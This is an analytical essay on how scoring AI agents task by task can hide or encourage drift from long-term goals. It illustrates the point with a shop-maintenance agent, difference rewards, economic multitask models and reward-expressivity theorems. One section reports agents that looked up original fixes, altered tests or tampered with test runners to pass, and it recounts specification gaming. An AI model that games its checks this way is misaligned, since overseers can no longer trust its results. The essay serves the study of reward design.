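# Agents rewarded task by task: how good local results can add up to a violated overall objective

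## Per-task rewards and the overall objective

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through a series of actions such as running commands, editing files or filling in forms. Developers mostly train and compare agents one task at a time. They score each task, then use the scores for training or average them for comparison. The people who use an agent usually want its work as a whole to achieve something over months or years, and good scores on individual tasks do not guarantee that it will.

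An agent that maintains an online shop's software might receive requests one by one to add gift vouchers, repair the address form and accept a second currency. For each request, the agent edits the code, and if the automated tests pass, the change ships and the agent earns a reward. The owners want these changes, but they also want the shop to load quickly, behave the same way on every page and be easy to modify a year from now. A *local reward* is the score for one change, computed from that change alone. The *global objective* is what the owners want from the whole year's work. *Per-task grading* means scoring each change separately and then adding or averaging the scores.

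### How agents learn from single tasks

In reinforcement learning, a program improves by trial and error. It receives a number, the reward, after it acts, and a training algorithm adjusts it to make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. The *policy* is the rule that picks the next action in each situation; in these agents, it is the language model itself. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of observations and actions in one run. *TRCA* (2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks, describes the usual setup, in which the policy attempts the same task several times from the same starting condition, and each attempt earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. This is an *outcome-only reward* because it ignores how the agent reached the result.

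The algorithm then compares the attempts. In the widely used method GRPO, each attempt's credit is (R − m) / s, where R is its reward and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Suppose the shop's agent tries the voucher task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success gets a credit of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely, including the clumsy ones. If one success left tidy code and the other left a mess, both get the same credit. Because the algorithm compares only attempts at the voucher task, the credit doesn't reflect how either version affects next month's work.

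Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards is this procedure with the reward coming from an automatic check. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, lists compilation, test results and test coverage among these checks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a minimal check as a short function. Its only inputs are the candidate code, the tests and a time limit, so it receives no information about earlier or later tasks. It copies the code and the tests into a temporary folder, which is deleted afterward, and runs the tests there. It returns 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails or the time runs out.

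Larger systems work the same way. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns the history of public software projects into training tasks for the team's models. The pipeline takes a change that a project has already accepted, separates the fix from the tests that came with it, restores the project to its state before the fix, and rewards the agent if its own fix passes the tests. The tests must fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code, and the pipeline repairs or drops any that don't. Each task therefore starts from code that the project's own developers left behind, so the agent does not have to work with code it wrote in earlier tasks.

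Developers have good reasons to reward agents task by task. For a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Several interviewees put the price of a task at roughly $200 to $2,000, and Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing for each task during training. Some interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, since it learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt passes. To reward the shop's agent for the state of the shop after a year, the developers would have to run the year dozens of times from the same start, wait for the results, and then work out which of several hundred changes deserved the credit. *TRCA* argues that one outcome at the end of a single run cannot reliably show what each action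 contributed. An outcome measured after a year would be a far less reliable guide. A test suite returns a result within minutes, for a change that is known to be the agent's.

Benchmarks also score agents task by task, for the same reasons, even when the tasks are long. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 tasks from nine fields and gives partial credit for intermediate goals, so its scores are much finer-grained than pass or fail. But each score is based on the final state of one task's container, the sealed-off computing environment in which the agent worked, and the headline figures are calculated from these per-task scores.

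### Three ways for the whole to fail

Every one of the shop agent's changes can pass while the year goes badly, and this can happen in three quite different ways.

The grade may omit something that matters in every task. Suppose the tests check only what the code does, and the agent writes each change as one long function with meaningless variable names. A reviewer could see the fault in any single change, but the tests don't score it. The Qwen Team say that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent", and that the rest may be found in offline discussions, a project's conventions or its maintainers' expectations. A researcher similarly told Barber and Denain that many solutions pass the tests, and some reflect better engineering decisions than others.

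The way an agent completes one task may make later tasks harder. Suppose that in March the owners ask for a discount for a large customer, and the agent writes that customer's name directly into the checkout code. The discount works and the tests pass, so the agent receives its reward. In June the owners want discounts for forty customers, and someone has to undo the March change first. The March reward doesn't reflect this extra work because the March task was scored before June.

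A limit may also apply only to the total. Suppose the checkout page takes 1 second to load in January, and the owners will tolerate 2. Each change to the page adds 5 milliseconds, which no customer could notice. After 200 such changes the page is exactly at its limit, and the next change exceeds it, though it adds no more time than the first. Consistency is also a property of the whole shop. A page may show dates with the day first or the month first, but all the shop's pages should use the same order. A requirement that no single task can satisfy or break alone is a *cross-task constraint*.

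Let r be the local reward for a change, q its readability and c the loading time it adds. When the reward omits a quality, the owners care about q but r has no term for it. When a change harms later tasks, it alters the code the next task starts from, but r contains nothing about that next task. When the total is limited, the owners require the sum of all the c's to stay below a budget B, but neither the sum nor B appears in any r. All three are cases of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the reward or grade in use and the objective it stands for.

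The boundaries are not perfectly sharp. An experienced reviewer might have objected to the March discount on sight, in which case a better grade for that one change would have caught it. The difference still matters for remedies, because much current work improves the grade within a task. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, have the model compare its own attempts at a task that had the same test result, and add a small reward for better debugging. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) addresses code that passes its tests but is wrong on inputs the tests never tried. It bases the reward on a program verifier, which checks code against a formal specification for all inputs. The share of unseen software issues that the agent resolved rose from 59.6% to 72.5%. These are real gains against omission, but a checkout change that is provably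 correct on every input can still add its 5 milliseconds.

### Lack of skill, and cheating the grader

Two more familiar failures superficially resemble this one. In the first, the agent cannot do the task. Per-task grading is designed to catch this. For example, if the agent cannot write a working currency converter, the tests fail and it scores zero.

An agent may also cheat. The Qwen Team found their models looking up the original fix, altering the tests or tampering with the program that runs them. They treat this *reward hacking* as a special kind of false positive, in which the output passes although the agent has not genuinely solved the task. It remains a problem, but it can be reduced. With a filter for badly made tasks and a monitor on the agent's behaviour, the share of tasks that their model resolved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56% across three variants of SWE-bench, a benchmark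 of real software bugs. The share it resolved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. In the shop, by contrast, the vouchers and the discount work, and every grade can be correct. An agent that never cheats can still ship 201 changes that together break the limit on loading time.

The classic example of cheating a single grader comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained an agent on the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route, not by advancing around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. In *Specification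 gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) explain that the reward for hitting targets changed the best policy from racing to circling.

OpenAI trained and scored the boat on whole races, and the failure is complete within one race, so anyone who watches a single run can see it. The boat would be an example of good local results and a lost race if each target counted as a task. The owners of the shop could inspect any single change and find the requested feature working, but they would learn nothing about the loading time in December.

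### Older versions of the problem

Operations researchers, who use scientific method to choose between courses of action, encountered this problem in the 1950s. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts tended to adopt the first plausible measure of success they thought of, and that calculating with the wrong measure answers the wrong question. McKean (1953) built on this in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, using "sub-optimisation" to mean choice among a narrow range of options by any level of an organisation below the top. Sub-optimisation is unavoidable because no management can compare everything with everything, but it can make a department more efficient by its own test while the firm's profits fall. For example, a delivery department that looks for the cheapest way to reach customers within 48 hours bears its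 own costs directly, and may overlook the costs its choice creates elsewhere in the firm.

McKean proposed giving the lower level the test that top executives would use if they had to supervise the problem themselves. Internal prices achieve this only in some cases. Soldiers who buy their clothing from an allowance will look after it, as the Defense Department would wish. But if they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from that allowance, McKean expected their choices to suit the department poorly.

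Steven Kerr brought the point to management research in 1975 with "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B", which argues that organisations reward one behaviour while hoping for another, and should bring the two into line. A later reply, *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), objects that researchers then reduced this advice to incentive pay, as if measuring a behaviour and paying for it were enough to obtain it.

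The same year, the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. People often shorten this observation, Goodhart's law, to the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the regularity may be genuine but depends on the institutions in force when the data were collected. Among human programmers, passing tests may go along with careful work because the same person cares about both. That reason for the correlation is gone when an agent is trained on the tests alone. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general pattern as using a metric so hard that further optimisation is useless or harmful.

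Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, extended the argument to AI and to society at large. Trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but badly for goals such as helping Bob decide whether he should. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search through an enormous number of strategies for achieving the measurable goal. People will use measurable stand-ins for what they care about, and for a while they will correct these stand-ins as they go wrong. Eventually, Christiano argues, the system will become too complicated to correct this way, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

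Readers disputed this forecast. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether the scenario is likely enough to be worth worrying about. Carl Shulman replied to Christiano that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse the damage, so the partly aligned state would not last. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. Much of this disagreement is about whether people can notice and correct a bad measure faster than optimisation exploits it, a question the shop's owners face on a smaller scale.

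### Incentive and concealment

The worry about per-task rewards contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

The incentive claim is that training on local reward pushes the agent's behaviour away from the global objective. Testing it requires comparing agents, such as the same model before and after training on local reward, or two copies trained on different rewards. In simplified settings, a mathematical proof can replace this comparison.

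The concealment claim is that per-task grading hides the agent's departure from the overall objective. The claim is based on comparing two measurements of the same work, the task scores and the state of the whole. It does not depend on how the agent came to behave as it does.

Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose training has taught the shop's agent to write slow code, but the owners track loading times. The incentive exists, but the problem is visible. Or suppose the agent was never trained on the shop's tests and has no habit of checking loading times. The page slows down while the scores stay high, but no reward caused it. Both cases involve *drift*, a growing distance between the accumulated result and the global objective, which does not require any change in the agent's own goals. Finding that code decays over a long run of passing tests is thus evidence of concealment,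 but it leaves open whether the reward caused the decay or the model never learned to maintain a large program.

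## When raising each task's score makes the whole worse

Local rewards can push an agent away from the global objective only if some change in its behavior raises a local reward and lowers the global objective. Let G be a number that measures the global objective, with higher values better. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2002) call a system of rewards *factored* if, whenever any one agent alone changes what it does at some moment and the consequences play out, that agent's own reward rises if and only if G rises. An agent therefore can't raise a factored reward through a change that lowers G. Wolpert and Tumer had many agents in mind, but their rewards are also indexed by time, so the condition also applies to one agent working through a list of tasks.

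Tasks that do not interact meet the condition. Suppose G is the sum of all the g_i, and each g_i depends only on how the agent does task i. If the shop's agent gains 3 points by correcting a misspelt word on the returns page, no other reward changes, so G also rises by 3.

When tasks do interact, a change to task i has two effects:

change in G = change in g_i + total change in all the other rewards

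The last term is the side effect. If it is negative and outweighs the gain in g_i, the agent earns more while the owners get less. This can happen even when G is exactly the sum of the local rewards. Wolpert and Tumer's *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) gives the example of rush-hour traffic. Total travel time is the sum of the drivers' times, yet drivers who each minimise their own time still jam the road.

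### Braess's paradox

In Braess's paradox, a new road makes every journey slower. In Wolpert and Tumer's version, two routes connect two towns. Each route has a narrow road, which takes 10x units of time when x travellers use it, and a wide road, which takes 50 + x. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. If six travellers split evenly between the routes, each spends 30 units on the narrow road and 53 on the wide one, for a total of 83.

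Now suppose a new link with a travel cost of 10 + x joins the two narrow roads, so that a traveller can use both and avoid the wide roads. A lone traveller's cost falls from 61 to 31. With six travellers, the first to take the link has a cost of 30 + 11 + 40 = 81, a saving of 2. But the second narrow road now carries four people, which adds 10 to the cost of each of the three who were already using it. The two who remain on the first route save 1 each because their wide road is emptier. The total cost for all six rises by 26. One of the three whose cost rose to 93 can then save 1 by taking the link as well.

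| Travellers on the link | Cost to the one who just moved | Total cost for all six |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 498 |
| 1 | 83 before, 81 after | 524 |
| 2 | 93 before, 92 after | 552 |

All six travellers now have a route total of 92. None can lower it by moving alone, since returning to an old route would raise it to 93. Each traveller who moved chose correctly by its own measure, but everyone's total is 9 higher than before the link opened.

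The example requires roads that slow down with use and enough travellers to congest them. The travellers must also respond to their own travel times and ignore the delays they cause others. The overall result can then be worse without anyone making a mistake or cheating.

### Side effects on later tasks

An agent working alone on one task at a time can still make earlier choices that worsen its later results. Wolpert and Tumer prove this with a single router, a device that forwards packets of data. At each step, the router sends one packet down link A or link B and incurs a penalty that depends on that link's share of the last 1,000 packets. If A's share is s, the penalty is s² on A and 1 − s on B.

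A router that always picks the link with the lower current cost will settle where the two costs are equal, at s = 0.618. This is *load balancing*, and it is the right choice for the current packet. But each packet also raises its link's cost for later packets, and at this split a packet on A adds twice as much to later costs as a packet on B. The router would do better over time with A's share at about 0.55. Wolpert and Tumer show that the average cost per packet is at least 0.380 with load balancing and at most 0.371 with the better split.

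That is a difference of only about 2 percent, for cost functions that Wolpert and Tumer chose to make the point. Their example shows that the best choice for every task can be a poor policy for the sequence, but not that the loss is usually large. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example where the loss is severe. An agent can reach a valuable goal, worth M, by way of a stepping stone, but it must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer attaches even a small reward to the stepping stone itself, an agent that maximises its average reward stays there, collecting M/20 per step, and never goes on to the goal.

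### Rewarding every task with the global result

An obvious remedy is to drop the local rewards and reward every agent with the global objective, G. This reward is trivially factored, but an agent can hardly tell what its own action contributed to it.

Suppose the shop's agent makes 300 changes in a year, and the developers reward each one with the year's overall result. If the changes' effects vary independently and by similar amounts, the other 299 together produce about 17 times as much variation in that result as the one being rewarded. The developers would need to run the whole year roughly 300 times to average that noise down to the size of one change's variation.

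In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert tested 100 agents that each decided whether to include one inaccurate measuring device in a set. The aim was to pick a set whose errors cancelled out. When every agent received G, the score for the whole set, as its reward, the agents had difficulty learning and did worse than a simple search that generated new combinations and kept one whenever it beat the best so far.

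Wolpert and Tumer call the missing property *learnability*, which is how much a reward varies with the agent's own action, divided by how much it varies with everything else. A reward that depends only on the agent's action is perfectly learnable, but in general a reward cannot be both perfectly learnable and factored. They prove this with an example in which the agent chooses a number x, the rest of the system supplies a number y, and G = x × y. Raising x increases G if y is positive and decreases it if y is negative. A factored reward would have to rise with x in the first case and fall with x in the second, which a reward that depends only on x cannot do.

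The shop agent's March discount for one customer was a quick and sensible solution if no other customer ever asks for one, but a bad solution if many do. The code and the test results are the same in both cases. A score computed from the March task alone gives the agent a clear signal to learn from, but only because it leaves out the facts that determine the global value.

### The difference reward

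Wolpert and Tumer's compromise is the *difference reward*:

D_i = G(everything as it happened) − G(the same, with contribution i replaced by a default)

D_i is factored because, when everything outside the agent's influence stays the same, switching between two ways of doing task i, a and b, changes the agent's reward by exactly as much as it changes the global objective G. The second term of D_i replaces the agent's contribution with the default whichever way the agent chose, so it has the same value in both cases. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels that term and leaves D_i(a) − D_i(b) = G(a) − G(b).

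If the first traveller to try the link had stayed at home, the other five would have had a total cost of 393. The total is 498 with that traveller on the old route and 524 with the traveller on the link, so the difference rewards are −105 and −131 respectively. Taking the link lowers the traveller's own cost by 2 but also lowers the difference reward by 26, so a traveller who follows the difference reward stays on the old route.

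The subtraction also removes much of the noise, because whatever the others would have contributed anyway appears in both terms and cancels. In one test problem, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights to visit a bar that is best with six visitors. Wolpert and Tumer calculate that the difference reward is about 11 times as learnable as G in this problem. In the test with inaccurate devices, agents did best with a variant of this reward that compares the agent's action with its average action.

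In return, the designer has to put a value on something that did not happen. To reward the March discount this way, the shop's owners would need to know how good the year would have been with some default in its place. The default does not have to be realistic. Wolpert and Tumer stress that the designer can set the contribution to zero in the record of events without working out how the system would really have evolved. But the replacement must then cover everything the contribution affected, which they call its *effect set*. If the owners delete the March discount from the record but leave in the June repairs it made necessary, the second term still depends on what the agent did in March, and the guarantee is lost. The owners would have to trace the discount's effects through the rest of the year, rerun the year without it, or rely on an estimate.

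An approximate difference reward was enough to help in Wolpert and Tumer's simulations of networks with 5 to 18 routers. They compared shortest-path routing, in which each router sent its packets along the lowest-cost path for those packets with full knowledge of current costs, with routing by simple learning programs. These programs were trained to increase a difference reward that ignored effects on later waves of traffic. On a network like the road example, under the heaviest load tested, opening an extra link raised the average cost per packet from 72.00 to 87.37 with shortest-path routing, but only from 72.25 to 73.41 with the learning routers. Wolpert and Tumer say that shortest-path routing cost up to 32 percent more than the learning routers, but their results include a larger gap of 41 percent (8.35 against 5.93 per packet).

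In these comparisons, however, an algorithm with full knowledge of the network's loads made some of the learning routers' decisions. Without any such help, the routers did worse than shortest-path routing on the network with the most choices. The simulations support the theory about which reward serves the overall objective, but they also show that such a reward is of little use to an agent that cannot learn from it.

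Even a perfect difference reward protects only against harmful changes made one at a time. Two changes to the shop might each do harm alone but help a great deal together, and an agent that considers them separately will make neither.

### Measured and unmeasured work

So far the harm has come from tasks that interfere with one another. Economists have studied a related case, in which one worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), a worker divides effort among several activities at some personal cost. The employer benefits from the work, observes noisy measures of some activities, and pays a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of measured performance.

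A small numerical case shows how this works. Suppose a programmer spends f days a month on new features, which the employer counts, and u days on upkeep, which it cannot measure. Let the programmer's personal cost be

½f² + ½u² + ½fu − 6f − 6u

The last two terms mean that the programmer is willing to do some of each without extra pay. The term ½fu means that more work on one makes the other more burdensome. If the employer pays p for each feature day, the programmer does best with f = 4 + 4p/3 and u = 4 − 2p/3.

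| Pay per feature day | Feature days | Upkeep days | Value if both are worth 1 a day | Value if upkeep is worth 3 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Stronger pay for features makes the programmer work more days in total, and the employer gets three times as many feature days but no upkeep. In this example, the pay harms the employer overall only if a day of upkeep is worth more than twice as much as a day of features. Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula gives the same threshold.

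The result also depends on the two activities competing for the worker's effort. If the term ½fu had a minus sign, so that work on features made upkeep easier, paying for features would increase effort on both. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that paying teachers for test results is more attractive if teaching basic skills makes higher-order thinking easier to teach, and less attractive if the two compete for the teacher's attention.

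In a more extreme version, effort is fully interchangeable between activities, and the employer gets no value unless the worker does some of the unmeasured work. A fixed wage with no incentive pay is then best, even for a worker who does not mind risk. In another version, close to the case of the shop, a worker produces output with an asset the employer owns, and nobody can measure how the asset's value changes. Any pay per unit of output draws all effort away from looking after the asset, so a fixed wage is again best if both activities matter enough. A company's code is an asset of this kind. Holmstrom and Milgrom use the model to explain why fast-food franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive pay.

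A language model does not tire or draw a salary, so the analogy needs some care. The closest equivalent of limited effort is a limit on time or on the amount of text the model may produce for a task. If tidying the code uses up part of that limit and makes the agent less likely to finish, training on test results will discourage tidying. If tidy code is just as likely to pass, training will neither encourage nor discourage it. The equivalent of a fixed wage is to leave test results out of training. This makes sense only if the model already does some of the unmeasured work, just as a fixed wage works only for a programmer who does some upkeep unpaid.

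### Objectives with missing attributes

Holmstrom and Milgrom's employer can choose how strongly to pay for what it measures. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, instead study a machine that pursues an incomplete objective without limit. In their model, people care about L attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. The machine's objective, the *proxy*, includes only some of these attributes. All L attributes depend on a shared resource, so once it is fully used, the machine can increase one attribute only by reducing another.

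Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. People value the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The total is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy, and no attribute can fall below zero. The machine then maximizes the proxy by setting these two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero. Compared with the best outcome, the proxy rises from 10 to 14.1 while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1. When the researchers simulated the process from a start with high diversity and well-being, the true total rose at first, then levelled off and fell. It eventually fell whichever two attributes they put in the proxy.

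They prove two theorems. The first is that if the machine's optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This need not be a disaster, since the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem adds the condition that, loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction is either impossible or undesirable. Under that condition, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy will eventually push people's welfare below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

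The assumptions are strong: the proxy never changes, optimisation continues without end, and every attribute uses up the shared resource. If writing clear variable names uses none of that resource, or helps the shop's agent pass the tests, the agent gains nothing by giving them up. Loading time fits the model much better, because every new feature adds to it and a page can become almost arbitrarily slow.

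Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to prevent the loss. If the machine can hold the omitted attributes constant, every gain in the proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to include the attributes that matter most at the time. This guarantees improvement as long as some attributes matter more than others, but only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly relative to the revisions. If the machine might destroy a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off at once. The shop's owners could add loading time to the agent's reward whenever the page became slow, provided they checked often enough to act before the agent did serious damage.

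### Whether the departure is inevitable

More recently, Wang and Huang (2026) reached a stronger conclusion without assuming endless optimisation. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, they argue that any optimised AI agent will neglect the qualities its evaluation does not cover, whatever the training method. They count this neglect as "reward hacking" even when the agent does not tamper with anything. Their main result rests on four axioms: the work has several qualities, the evaluation has fewer dimensions than the work, the agent responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite.

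The proof adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Each quality i has a true value w_i. The agent acts as if it gave the quality a weight of λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i if the evaluation covers it, and only (1 − λ)w_i if not. Here r_i is the reward for the quality, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The uncovered qualities therefore have the lowest weight relative to their true value, and the agent puts too little effort into them.

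This follows from the formula, but the loss may range from trivial to serious. Suppose an agent has 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split is 5 and 5, but the evaluation covers only the first quality and rewards it at its true value. If λ is 0.1, the agent splits its effort about 5.5 to 4.5 and the designers lose 0.1 percent of the achievable value. If λ is 0.5, the split is 8 to 2 and the loss is 5 percent. If λ is 0.9, the agent spends almost no effort on the second quality and the loss is 23 percent.

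A more serious problem is that the axioms do not imply the formula. The second axiom allows any evaluation with fewer dimensions than the work. A single score equal to the sum of the two qualities satisfies it, because the score has one dimension and the work has two. An agent that maximises this score will divide its effort 5 and 5, as the designers want. The proof excludes this case by assuming that some qualities receive no reward, which is a much stronger assumption than a limited number of dimensions. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes the general point that compressing an objective into one number does not prove that hacking must occur, because the number may still rank outcomes correctly.

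Wang and Huang anticipate a version of this objection and reply that a single score lets the agent improve in only one direction and leaves all the others uncontrolled. But the designers need control only in the direction that increases their own objective. A single score discards much of the information about the work, which does no harm if that information doesn't affect which outcome is better.

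Wang and Huang's argument is more convincing as a conditional one. An agent will do too little of something valuable if the reward gives that thing no weight, if it competes for effort with what the reward covers, and if training moves the agent towards the reward. They note that the distortion shrinks when work on a covered quality also improves an uncovered one. Per-task rewards often meet the first condition, since a score computed from one task cannot include a total across tasks. Whether the other two hold depends on the task and the training.

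Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents gain tools, because each pair of tools can interact. If every pair does, evaluators have at least 55 qualities to check with 10 tools and at least 5,050 with 100. Evaluators who can make only five checks per tool would cover at most 91 percent of these qualities with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100. The same arithmetic applies to tasks, since 200 changes to the shop form 19,900 pairs. But the number of interactions is a poor guide to how many measurements evaluators need. One timer on the checkout page captures the combined effect of all 200 changes on loading time, including any interactions among them. It is harder to know which measurements of the whole to make, and some properties, such as how easy the code will be to modify next year, have no comparably simple measurement.

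Other claims of inevitability are also conditional. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls the tendency to exploit a flawed proxy inevitable when the objective is compressed, optimisation is unconstrained and the evaluation never changes. Developers can change all three conditions. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) contains a theorem titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", which states that, under certain conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as optimisation of a proxy intensifies. The true reward may rise and then fall, but it may also rise throughout, in which case more optimisation never does harm.

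The most general result comes from Skalse and colleagues in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates it. A proxy is *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, which is close to the definition of a factored reward. When the available policies include a continuous range in every direction, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does or, trivially, ranks them all equally. When the list of policies is finite, under a mild condition there is always an unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. A language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the continuous case is probably the closer match, and there will almost always be a change that raises the local reward and lowers the true one. The theorem does not identify that change or show that training would find it.

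## What a grader that sees one task at a time cannot detect

Per-task grading can hide a failure, whatever caused it. This happens when two sets of work receive the same score on every task but only one meets the global objective. No way of adding or weighting the scores can then tell them apart. In the three cases below, the grader judges each task correctly by its own standard, so better tests for single tasks would not help.

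### A limit on the total

Suppose the shop's owners plan 30 changes to the search page and will accept at most 100 milliseconds (ms) of extra delay in total. An automatic check rejects any change that adds more than 5 ms. The agent makes 30 changes that add 4 ms each. All 30 pass, and the page ends up 120 ms slower. If each change had added 3 ms, the total would have been an acceptable 90 ms, but all 30 would have passed with the same scores.

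An outcome-only reward keeps only a 1 or a 0, so the information is lost when the check turns a measurement into a pass. If the check recorded the milliseconds instead, anyone could add them up across tasks.

A stricter check can protect the total by giving each change a *quota*. Dividing 100 ms by 30 allows about 3.3 ms per change, and 30 changes that stay within that quota cannot break the limit. But the quota also rejects harmless sets of changes. If one change needs 20 ms for a better search method and the other 29 add 1 ms each, the total is only 49 ms, yet the 20 ms change fails. The owners could give that change a larger quota in advance, but the other 29 would then have to share the remaining 80 ms, or about 2.8 ms each. Separate quotas always involve this trade-off because every change might use its full quota, so the quotas are safe only if they add up to 100 ms or less.

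The quota also depends on the number of changes. If the owners end up requesting 40, each can pass at 3.3 ms while the total reaches 132 ms.

Real timings also vary from one measurement to the next. Suppose the measured effect of each change has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 ms. A true effect of 4 ms is then only 0.4 standard deviations from zero, too small to distinguish from no effect in a single measurement. Independent errors partly cancel, so the sum of 30 measurements has a standard deviation of 10 × √30, or about 55 ms. The total of 120 ms is about 2.2 standard deviations from zero, which is fairly good evidence that the page has slowed down.

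They are still poor evidence that the page has broken its limit, because 120 ms is less than 0.4 standard deviations above the 100 ms limit. Comparing the page before the first change with the page after the last would be much better. If that single comparison also has an error of 10 ms, the slowdown is 12 standard deviations above zero and 2 above the limit.

### Two choices that have to match

Recording milliseconds instead of passes solves the problem of the total, but more detailed scores do not help with consistency. Suppose the agent builds two pages in separate tasks, and both must show dates in the same order. Either page can put the day or the month first, but a grader that sees only one page cannot tell whether the other matches.

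Let the first page score p_A or p_B, depending on the option, and let the second score q_A or q_B. Then:

total for AA + total for BB = (p_A + q_A) + (p_B + q_B)

total for AB + total for BA = (p_A + q_B) + (p_B + q_A)

Both lines add the same four numbers, so they are equal. If AA and BB each had a higher total than AB and BA, the first line would be larger than the second. So no choice of scores can rank both acceptable results above both unacceptable ones. Averaging the scores or weighting one page more doesn't change this, because the argument holds for any four numbers.

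The owners can avoid the problem by choosing an order themselves, just as programming teams write style guides to keep their code consistent. If they choose to put the day first and give each page 1 point for doing so and 0 otherwise, AA scores 2, AB and BA score 1, and BB scores 0. An agent that maximises this total will produce consistent pages. BB ranks last although it is just as good as AA, but that hardly matters if the owners don't mind which order they get.

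This remedy works only for conventions that someone has thought of in advance. It also causes problems when the better option depends on later work. For example, the best way to store customer addresses may depend on which countries the shop later serves, but every part of the shop has to store them the same way.

### What rewards can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove a more general result of this kind in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They study *Markov* reward functions, which depend only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. They represent a designer's wish as a *set of acceptable policies*, which can be any non-empty set of deterministic policies, meaning policies that assign one fixed action to each state. A reward function expresses the wish if all the acceptable policies earn the highest possible expected total reward from the starting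 state and all other policies earn less. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may earn different totals, as long as each earns more than every unacceptable policy.

Their main theorem is that, in some environments, no Markov reward function expresses certain wishes about which policies are acceptable. The same holds for some wishes that rank policies or trajectories. The proof uses an environment with two states and two actions, in which an acceptable policy must use each action in exactly one state. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns this into the date example. In another example, an agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

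The theorem proves that such cases exist, but not that most wishes are like this. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, to deterministic policies, and to rewards that ignore history. In the two-state example, no such reward works even if we change how the environment responds to actions or how much later rewards count.

Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward function for a given environment or shows that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward function, and the share of such sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike.

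In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) extend this work to objectives that combine several rewards. They prove that a single Markov reward can rank all policies in the same order as the combined objective only if that objective amounts to a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore can't capture an objective that requires one total to reach a threshold and then maximises another. The owners have such an objective if they want as many features as possible within 100 ms, although Skalse and Abate's thresholds apply to expected totals, not to the total in a single run.

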